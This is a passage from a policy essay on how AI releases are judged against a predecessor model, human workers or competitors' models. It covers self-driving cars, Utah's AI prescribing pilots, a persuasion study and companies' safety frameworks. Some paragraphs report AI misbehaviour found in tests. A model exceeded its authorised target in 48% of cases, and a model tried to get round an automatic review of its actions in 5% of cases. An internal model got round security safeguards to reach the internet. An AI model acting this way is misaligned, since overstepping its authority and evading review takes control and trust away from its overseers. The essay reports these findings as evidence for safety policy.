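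Under certain conditions, developers can send the full report on a model up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. But the large model qualifies as a reference only once the AI Office has received its report, and it is unclear whether the interim report is enough. A developer that wants to use the exemptions on launch day would therefore be wise to send the full report on time.

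### Comparisons in published system cards

By late 2026 no developer appears to have publicly cited the clause. Some may still have used it, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the exemptions cover the duty to publish a summary.

The closest public parallel is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025). The company had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro against its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", and the model reached none of them. Because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, the company relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results and deemed the smaller model acceptable for deployment. The reasoning is much the same as in Appendix 2, although Google DeepMind cites its own framework, not the Code.

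In July 2026, Google DeepMind used a similar argument for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), relying on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described as the most generally capable model at the time. The argument was harder to make in this case because Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on every benchmark that the model card gives for both. It scored 49% against 12% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

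Google DeepMind acknowledged that the new model excelled at coding and agentic work, but found no material increase in the areas its framework covers. It also ran extra cyber tests because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold there, and the new model stayed below the critical level. This judgement about risk may well be sound, but under Appendix 2 a rise from 12% to 49% would be hard to call minor, and METR lists MLE-Bench among its examples of tests for loss of control. A developer that compares general ability can therefore reach a different conclusion from one that compares only selected dangers.

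Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model and had a separate rule for later versions. In its 2026 model cards, the company considers whether a later model has "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance in the areas of concern. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, had its own assessment, in which it reached the alert thresholds for cyber risk and for one level of biological and chemical risk, but not the critical levels. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on that assessment for the next model.

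OpenAI was more cautious with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship, Sol, and two smaller, cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, though OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model.

Developers also compare their flagship models with earlier ones, but mainly to describe behaviour. Drawing on an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but the test covers one kind of failure and provides little evidence about others.

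A broader comparison covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulated deployment. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports from the system card that Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. Astra never tried to get round an automatic review of its actions, whereas Sol tried to in 5% of cases. Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5 in June showed less change, with the level of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, described by Anthropic as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

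None of the three companies appears to require, as a general condition of release, that a model be no worse than its predecessor. The clearest evidence is that Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.8 Flash even though it scored 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on an automated multilingual safety test. The company called the decline slight, and its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". The model did have to meet "required launch thresholds" for child safety.

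For the most severe risks, comparison with the predecessor has more influence on Google DeepMind's decisions. If a later model shows no material increase, the company can rely on an earlier assessment. If it does show one, the company assesses the new model and may still release it. That decision then depends more on the critical levels and safeguards.

### If the predecessor was never safe enough

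One objection to this baseline is that the predecessor may have been too dangerous. If nobody can estimate absolute risk, as supporters of comparison often argue, nobody has shown that the old model's risk was acceptable.

Under the Code, a model released since the chapter appeared can serve as a reference only if its developer has assessed it in full and found its risks acceptable. It can lose that status if later evidence undermines the finding. A new model is therefore compared with one whose own assessment did not depend on exemptions. That assessment may still have been flawed, because the developer judged the risks largely by its own criteria. But it normally includes tests by independent evaluators, and the AI Office has the report and can examine the reasoning.

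The reply fails for models released before July 10, 2025. They need no assessment under the Code, no finding that their risks are acceptable and no report to the AI Office. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three meet the acceptance condition solely because of their release dates. The remaining protection is that the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable, but a developer that has tested a model only lightly is less likely to have found such grounds.

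Claude 4 Opus was not obviously harmless. METR notes that Anthropic, as a precaution, treated it as possibly having reached a threshold for biological risk and added safeguards. A new model with the same knowledge would fail the test of known differences if its safeguards were weaker, but could pass if they were the same, even if those safeguards had never been good enough.

The exemption is becoming less important at the frontier, because a model that relies on it can be at most marginally more capable than one from the first half of 2025. It could still cover small, cheap models for years, since the chapter sets no expiry date for the older reference models. A developer that wanted a sounder baseline could first put the old model through the full assessment, and would then no longer need the exemption.

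## The case for comparing a model with people who do the same work

A developer that doubts whether its old model was ever safe enough can compare the new one with the people who do the work now. Doctors prescribe the wrong drug, engineers delete databases and drivers hit pedestrians, and they will keep doing so at roughly the same rate as long as they do the work. An AI system that takes over the work and causes less harm spares some people an injury, even if it is far from perfect.

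### What it costs to wait

Suppose people cause harm at a rate *h* per task and an AI system would cause it at a lower rate *a*. If the system could take over *N* tasks a year, each year of delay would lead to (*h* − *a*) × *N* more harms than releasing it. A regulator that insists on a much safer system has to weigh these additional harms against what the delay achieves.

In an invented example, a country's drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and automated vehicles would kill 800 if they replaced every driver. The regulator can approve the vehicles now or wait three years for better ones that would kill 500. Waiting would lead to 600 more deaths over those three years. It would have no benefit if the manufacturers would have reached 500 by then anyway, since they can update vehicles already on the road. Waiting helps only if early approval would slow the manufacturers down, perhaps because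 they would have less reason to improve a product they could already sell. If early approval delayed the better vehicles by two years, 300 more people would die in each of those years, which would offset the 600 lives saved by not waiting.

The British Department for Transport makes a version of this argument in its consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026). It expects that holding self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than a careful human driver would delay their introduction and the resulting improvement in road safety.

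The harm caused by delaying a release is a stronger argument for comparing a model with people than for comparing it with its predecessor. A developer can withdraw an unsafe old model, but no government will take every human driver off the road while it waits for better software. But this argument applies only to work that people would otherwise do.

### Which people

"People who do the same work" can mean at least four things:

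- The average person: all the harm that people cause in this work, divided by all the work they do, including the work of those who are tired, drunk or negligent.
- The careful and competent person: someone who has the necessary skills and is using them.
- The expert: one of the best at the job.
- The person using ordinary tools: the same worker with the software and checks that normally come with the job.

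Suppose an AI system that renews prescriptions makes 6 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. With these invented figures for doctors, the result depends on which doctor the regulator has in mind:

| Human baseline | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals | Result for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 9 | Pass |
| Careful and competent doctor | 7 | Pass |
| Specialist | 3 | Fail |
| Average doctor with software that flags drug interactions | 5 | Fail |

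A fair comparison gives doctors and the AI system the tools each would have in practice. If most doctors already use the software, the last row is the best guide to what patients would experience without the AI system. But the developer could connect the same software to its own product. If the software caught the same share of errors there, the system's error rate would fall from 6 to about 3.3, and the system would pass.

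Driverless trains raise the same difficulty. Suppose a train driver wrongly passes 10 red signals in every million, and an automatic brake stops the train safely in 9 of those cases. An automated driver that keeps the brake can make 10 such mistakes per million signals and still match the existing railway, but a system that replaces both the driver and the brake can make only one. Drivers also notice fallen trees and people on the track, which a signalling specification doesn't cover. A railway that counts only missed signals will set the human baseline too low, because it leaves out accidents that drivers prevent.

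The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. To predict how total harm will change, a regulator needs the error rate of the people whose work the model will take over. A careful and competent person is a more natural baseline for setting a standard of conduct. A hospital wouldn't hire a doctor just because she was no worse than an average that included impaired doctors.

Average human performance can also be worse than most people's. If 100 drivers each drive a million miles, and ninety of them have one crash each while the other ten have 11 each, there are 200 crashes and the average is two. An automated car as safe as the average driver would have twice as many crashes as each of the ninety safer drivers. The total would fall from 200 to 110 if only the ten dangerous drivers switched to it, but rise to 290 if only the ninety safer ones did.

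### The standard in driving law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of comparison. Section 2 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The draft principles of June 2026 set the minimum at the level of the careful and competent driver and no higher. The Department for Transport considers this stricter than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted, and people who can drive well but don't always take care.

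Before the Act, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland asked the public about three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. Opinions were so divided that the commissions left the choice to the transport secretary.

The draft contains no numerical target. Trials in Britain are too small to show a difference in accident rates, the police data are unreliable in some regions, and accident statistics arrive only after the vehicles are on the road. Officials will examine behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, but it defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.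 That standard sounds closer to an expert's, so the same words can mean rather different things in the two countries.

The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also have a careful driver's safety record. This is reasonable for people, but software might drive smoothly for months and then fail to recognise something that any learner driver would. The Act offers some protection by also requiring the government to assess the whole self-driving fleet's performance every year.

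UN rules describe the human standard in almost the same way. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The draft, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" as a "general concept". Manufacturers must also show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring vehicles in use (UN News, 2026). The UN rules therefore require a system to match a human driver, but matching one is not enough for approval.

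French law applies GAME, the rail principle, to automated road transport without mentioning a human driver. Article R. 3152-2 of the transport code uses almost the same words as the decree on metros and trams. A town that replaces a bus line with driverless shuttles could presumably compare them with the old buses and their drivers. It would have to account for foreseeable traffic on that route. STRMTG expects a separate safety analysis for every route because each has its own risks, so a national average for human drivers would be a poor basis for comparison.

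If no comparable system exists, the article allows a specific safety study instead. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to carry one out. The analyst lists every hazard and, for each one, either applies a technical standard from another field, after showing that it is suitable, or analyses the risk explicitly, with or without a numerical target. An annex gives accident rates for such studies, so the record of ordinary traffic can still influence the result.

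### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo's researchers give more weight to human crashes in the places where Waymo drives most. They count every crash that meets the criteria, whoever was at fault.

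| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 183 and 80), assuming the human rates are exact. Waymo's intervals also allow for uncertainty in the human rates, but this makes little difference because people drive so many miles. The interval is widest for serious injuries because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that average drivers would have had.

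The human injury rate includes a correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo puts their share at 32%, based on national estimates, but the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%, so the result doesn't depend on the correction. The human rates for the other two outcomes aren't corrected in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if it can obtain the police report, so its count of three may be slightly too low.

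Other differences are harder to correct. The method doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the human fleet includes old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo chose the methods and published the results itself, but its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can download the data. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Department for Transport cites research on 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for the overall driving population.

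A more basic criticism is that these comparisons include all drivers, even drunk ones, whereas British and UN rules refer to careful ones. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Still, a careful driver would need to have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver to equal Waymo. That is a demanding standard, though some drivers may well meet it.

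Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by using a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests. It compares the software's crash record with that of human drivers only after release, as a check on that decision. Similarly, the developer of a new AI model can't compare the model's record with that of human workers until customers have been using it for months.

### AI prescribing in Utah

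Utah has tried to get around this by letting AI systems take on a doctor's work in stages. Since 2024 the state has been able to temporarily waive some of its rules for companies that agree to close monitoring. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

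ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of the Nolla pilot, which runs until October 2027. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

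Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with one another. If two clinicians would disagree on 4% of the same cases, the system matches a clinician's judgment about as often as another clinician would, but if they would disagree on only 1%, the system is noticeably worse. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, gives this more useful comparison for Doctronic, reporting that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

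Agreement between a doctor and an AI system is only a substitute for an error rate, because both can choose the same wrong drug, and when they disagree either may be right. The seriousness of the disagreements also matters. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, the office knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits.

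In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a doctor was still approving every renewal and the pilot was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a fair answer for the first stage, when a doctor and the AI system work together, but it doesn't show that the system will meet the same standard once the doctor checks only a sample of renewals.

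Some patients would not have seen a doctor at all. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the aim is to help people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care. For those who would go without, the alternative is untreated acne, so a system that makes more mistakes than a dermatologist might still do more good than harm.

### From one task to a general-purpose model

Utah is judging one task with a short list of treatments. A frontier model's customers will use it for thousands of tasks, and it may be safer than people at some and more dangerous at others. To compare the whole model with human workers, a developer would need an error rate for each job, weighted by how much of that job customers give to the model, and nobody has those figures. For now, the human baseline is better suited to decisions about particular uses, such as whether a coding agent may work on a company's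 live database, than to the decision to release the model at all.

Good data on human performance is scarce even for single tests. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between people and models. They offer a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting such comparisons.

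A carelessly chosen baseline could mislead. Suppose a developer pays freelance programmers by the task to change an unfamiliar database, and they delete something important in 1% of cases. The company's own engineers, who know the system and would have to repair the damage, might do so in 0.03%. An agent that does so in 0.5% of cases makes the mistake half as often as the freelancers but about 17 times as often as the engineers it would replace.

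### When matching an expert is a warning

Being at least as good as people counts in a model's favor when the work is useful, but against it when the capability is dangerous. If a model is as good as an expert at planning a cyberattack or manipulating voters, its developer has a reason to add safeguards or delay the release.

The clearest measurements concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

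The researchers compared AI with ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI system and seeing what it would have written in their place.

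| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

AI beat every human group it was compared with, so the choice of human baseline changes only the size of its lead. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

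The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI system wrote 294 words almost at once. The system's lead over the debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points, only when the researchers held the system to human length and speed. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for a release decision, because a political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. As a possible safeguard, a developer could limit the length and speed of replies on political subjects, though this would inconvenience people who want a long, quick answer.

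The study is limited as evidence of danger because the conversations were in text and typically lasted 14 minutes, and persuading someone to give to charity is not harmful. But a model doesn't have to beat experts to increase risk, so while parity with human workers may be good enough for accidents, it is a poor limit for misuse. Expert persuaders are few and expensive, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI removes the shortage of workers that has held back scams and disinformation. A model that was only as persuasive as an ordinary person, but could hold a million conversations at once, would give a fraudster a new capability.

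### Shared faults and unfamiliar errors

Even for accidents, equal error rates can come with different risks. Suppose 1,000 doctors each renew one prescription a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error. On average there is one serious error a day, and a day with ten would be extremely rare. Now suppose one AI system handles all 1,000 renewals. It normally makes no errors, but it has a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000 and affects every patient. The average is still one serious error a day, but the errors come 1,000 at a time. There is a 48% chance that the flaw won't appear in the first two years, and the system will seem perfect until it does.

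The doctors and the AI system are equal in a comparison of averages. If the errors were fatal, the weighting that the Swiss railways use for large accidents would count the AI system's errors about 32 times as heavily. A developer can correct a shared flaw in every copy at once, whereas 1,000 doctors have to learn from their mistakes separately, but this doesn't prevent the first set of errors. Keeping some of the work with people, or with a different AI system, would limit the damage.

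AI systems also make different mistakes from people. At intersections, Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes where average drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end collisions the reduction was only 48%, from 169 to 88, so these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Other drivers may have caused many of them. Since Waymo had fewer crashes in every category it lists, the different pattern is no reason to prefer human drivers. The choice would be harder if passengers were safer but pedestrians were at greater risk, and under the British draft principles, officials should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

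Deliberate attacks are a more serious difference, and an error rate from ordinary patients doesn't measure that risk. Outside testers found that Doctronic's system may be vulnerable to users who try to abuse it. The Utah office replied that safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that the system can't dispense controlled substances without authorisation. People try to deceive doctors too, but the same trick may not work on every doctor, whereas it can work on every copy of an AI system.

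### Responsibility and public expectations

A doctor who harms a patient can lose her licence, and a dangerous driver can go to prison. An AI system can't be punished in these ways, so some critics would not accept it even if its error rate were the same as a human's. One answer is to make a company or a person responsible. The British Act creates new regulated bodies for this purpose. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that a vehicle that can drive itself for a whole journey must have an operator who keeps it roadworthy and responds to breakdowns, as well as a company that answers for its self-driving.

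In Utah, Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems its AI system creates, according to Drug Topics (2026). One of its doctors will remain the named prescriber even in the later stages, when the system decides alone. This gives an injured patient someone to sue, but a doctor who never saw the case can't have taken much care over it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, also told Marketplace (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because courts have rarely had to consider the question. Still, a company that expects to pay for every serious error has a strong reason to prevent errors, perhaps a stronger one than an individual doctor has.

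The public may also want AI to be clearly safer than people. Everyone who answered the law commissions' consultation thought that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the British government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against, and several wanted a more ambitious standard. People who answer government consultations are not a representative sample. The government also commissioned six public workshops, where support for the standard was moderate and grew once participants understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A survey by DG Cities, which the government cites, found that a standard above the competent and careful driver could significantly increase public support for self-driving vehicles.

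This evidence concerns cars, and people may feel differently about software that writes code or renews a prescription. But it weakens the argument from delay, which assumes that people will use a system as soon as a regulator allows it. In the invented country with 1,000 road deaths a year, suppose one type of vehicle would cut deaths to 800 if it did all the driving. If people use it for only a tenth of their driving, it saves 20 lives a year. A safer type that would cut deaths to 500 saves 200 a year if people trust it enough to use it for 40% of their driving. A stricter standard could therefore save more lives than an earlier release, provided the wait is short and the higher standard does increase public trust.

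## The case for comparing a model with what competitors already offer

People who can't get a new AI model, including criminals, may use a competitor's model rather than go back to human workers or the developer's older model. If the competitor's model is equally capable but has weaker safeguards, the developer's strict safeguards may prevent little harm. They may even cause some by sending customers to the less careful competitor.

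### What strict safeguards achieve when a laxer model is available

Suppose 100 people try to write malicious software with a developer's model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If no other model can help them, the safeguards prevent 90 attacks. Now suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model without such safeguards, and a share *s* of the 90 switch to it and succeed. The number of attacks that the safeguards prevent falls to

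90 × (1 − *s*)

If half of them switch, the safeguards prevent 45 attacks, and if nine in ten switch, only 9. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block honest users, such as people testing their own company's security. A developer might reasonably accept those drawbacks to prevent 90 attacks but not 9.

For accidents, what matters is where the customers go. In the invented example of the coding agents, the new agent takes 4 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks and the competitor's model takes 8. Suppose the developer can cut its own rate to 3 by making the agent ask permission before every deletion, but some customers find this tiresome and move a share *m* of the tasks to the competitor. The average rate across all the tasks is then

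3 × (1 − *m*) + 8 × *m* = 3 + 5*m*

If more than a fifth of the tasks move, this exceeds the original 4, and the extra safeguard would do more harm than good.

A careful developer may also lose influence if it falls behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

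### From open models to competitors

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much such models add to the risk of misuse from technology that people already have. If a search engine finds the same dangerous instructions just as quickly, a model that repeats them adds little. They proposed a six-step analysis, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

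1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk from releasing the parameters.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low in some cases, but that research on misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to characterise it. Their conclusion therefore does not justify releasing every open model.

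In a related policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and others named existing technologies and closed models as two possible baselines for open models. Using closed models as the baseline already means comparing one company's product with another's. But the brief used these comparisons to find out what open release adds to the risk, whereas AI companies later used similar reasoning to decide when they could weaken their own safeguards. The companies' clauses are much less detailed than the six steps.

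### The clauses in company frameworks

By October 2025, at least six companies referred in their safety frameworks to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Anthropic has since rewritten its clause. The other five, in the versions that GovAI examined, differ in what the comparison can change:

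| Company | Version | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards that the company requires |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How well the company protects a model against theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the "critical" threshold at all |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much dangerous help a model is judged to add to existing tools, including open-weight models |
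| Amazon | February 2025 | How much a model is judged to add to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's clause, which was not in its first framework in 2023, has the most explicit conditions. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

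OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied the framework to Astra, which the company thought might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's clause has become narrower. Its first framework, from 2024, had no such clause. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that line. It kept a clause that lets it adjust security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company also argues that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

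Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this. Read literally, the test means that if two companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist in making a biological weapon, neither model reaches the threshold because neither is unique. The second company to build such a model would never have to treat it as critical, and once that company released its model, the first could stop treating its own as critical too.

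### How Anthropic reversed its clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. Its example was an emergency in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence.

Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that it would add only a little to that risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

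The commitment was otherwise strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry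 should do.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for caution. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". This last reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. But being unable to protect a dangerous model from theft is as much a reason not to train it as to drop the requirement. It is a reason to go ahead only if others will train such models anyway.

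Anthropic also described its earlier policy as committing it to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That isn't quite right, because the policy had contained the competitor exception since October 2024. The rewrite changed what happens by default when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. For the most capable models, the two policies compare roughly as follows:

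| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Adequate safeguards required | Strong argument for safety required, with delay if necessary |
| All that have or will soon have one can argue strongly that it is safe | Adequate safeguards required | Must match or exceed their safety, with delay if necessary |
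| One lacks equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | May lower its safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Adequate safeguards required | No commitment to delay |

The last row may be the most important, because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. The old policy kept the safeguards in place when Anthropic was uncertain about competitors, but under the new one Anthropic commits to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful.

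Third, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

The new policy requires more disclosure. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

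These provisions changed little between February and July. Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment requires it. It also changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, on which the two commitments to delay depend. The February definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualified if the pace of AI progress had doubled, or Anthropic expected it to, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further.

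Many outsiders considered the February decision a broken promise, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A promise to stop whatever others do could leave the least careful company in front, but it offers little protection if it lapses when competition becomes intense, because that is when it is most needed.

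Anthropic has since slowed down, though no commitment required it to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) both describe a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors when they delay, although Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after its announcement.

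These delays show that companies can exercise some caution on their own despite competition. But six weeks is short, and Amodei still considers it infeasible to stop AI development. He wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly shows how much more caution a company will accept if its competitors have to accept it too.

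### Models weaker than an open-weight one

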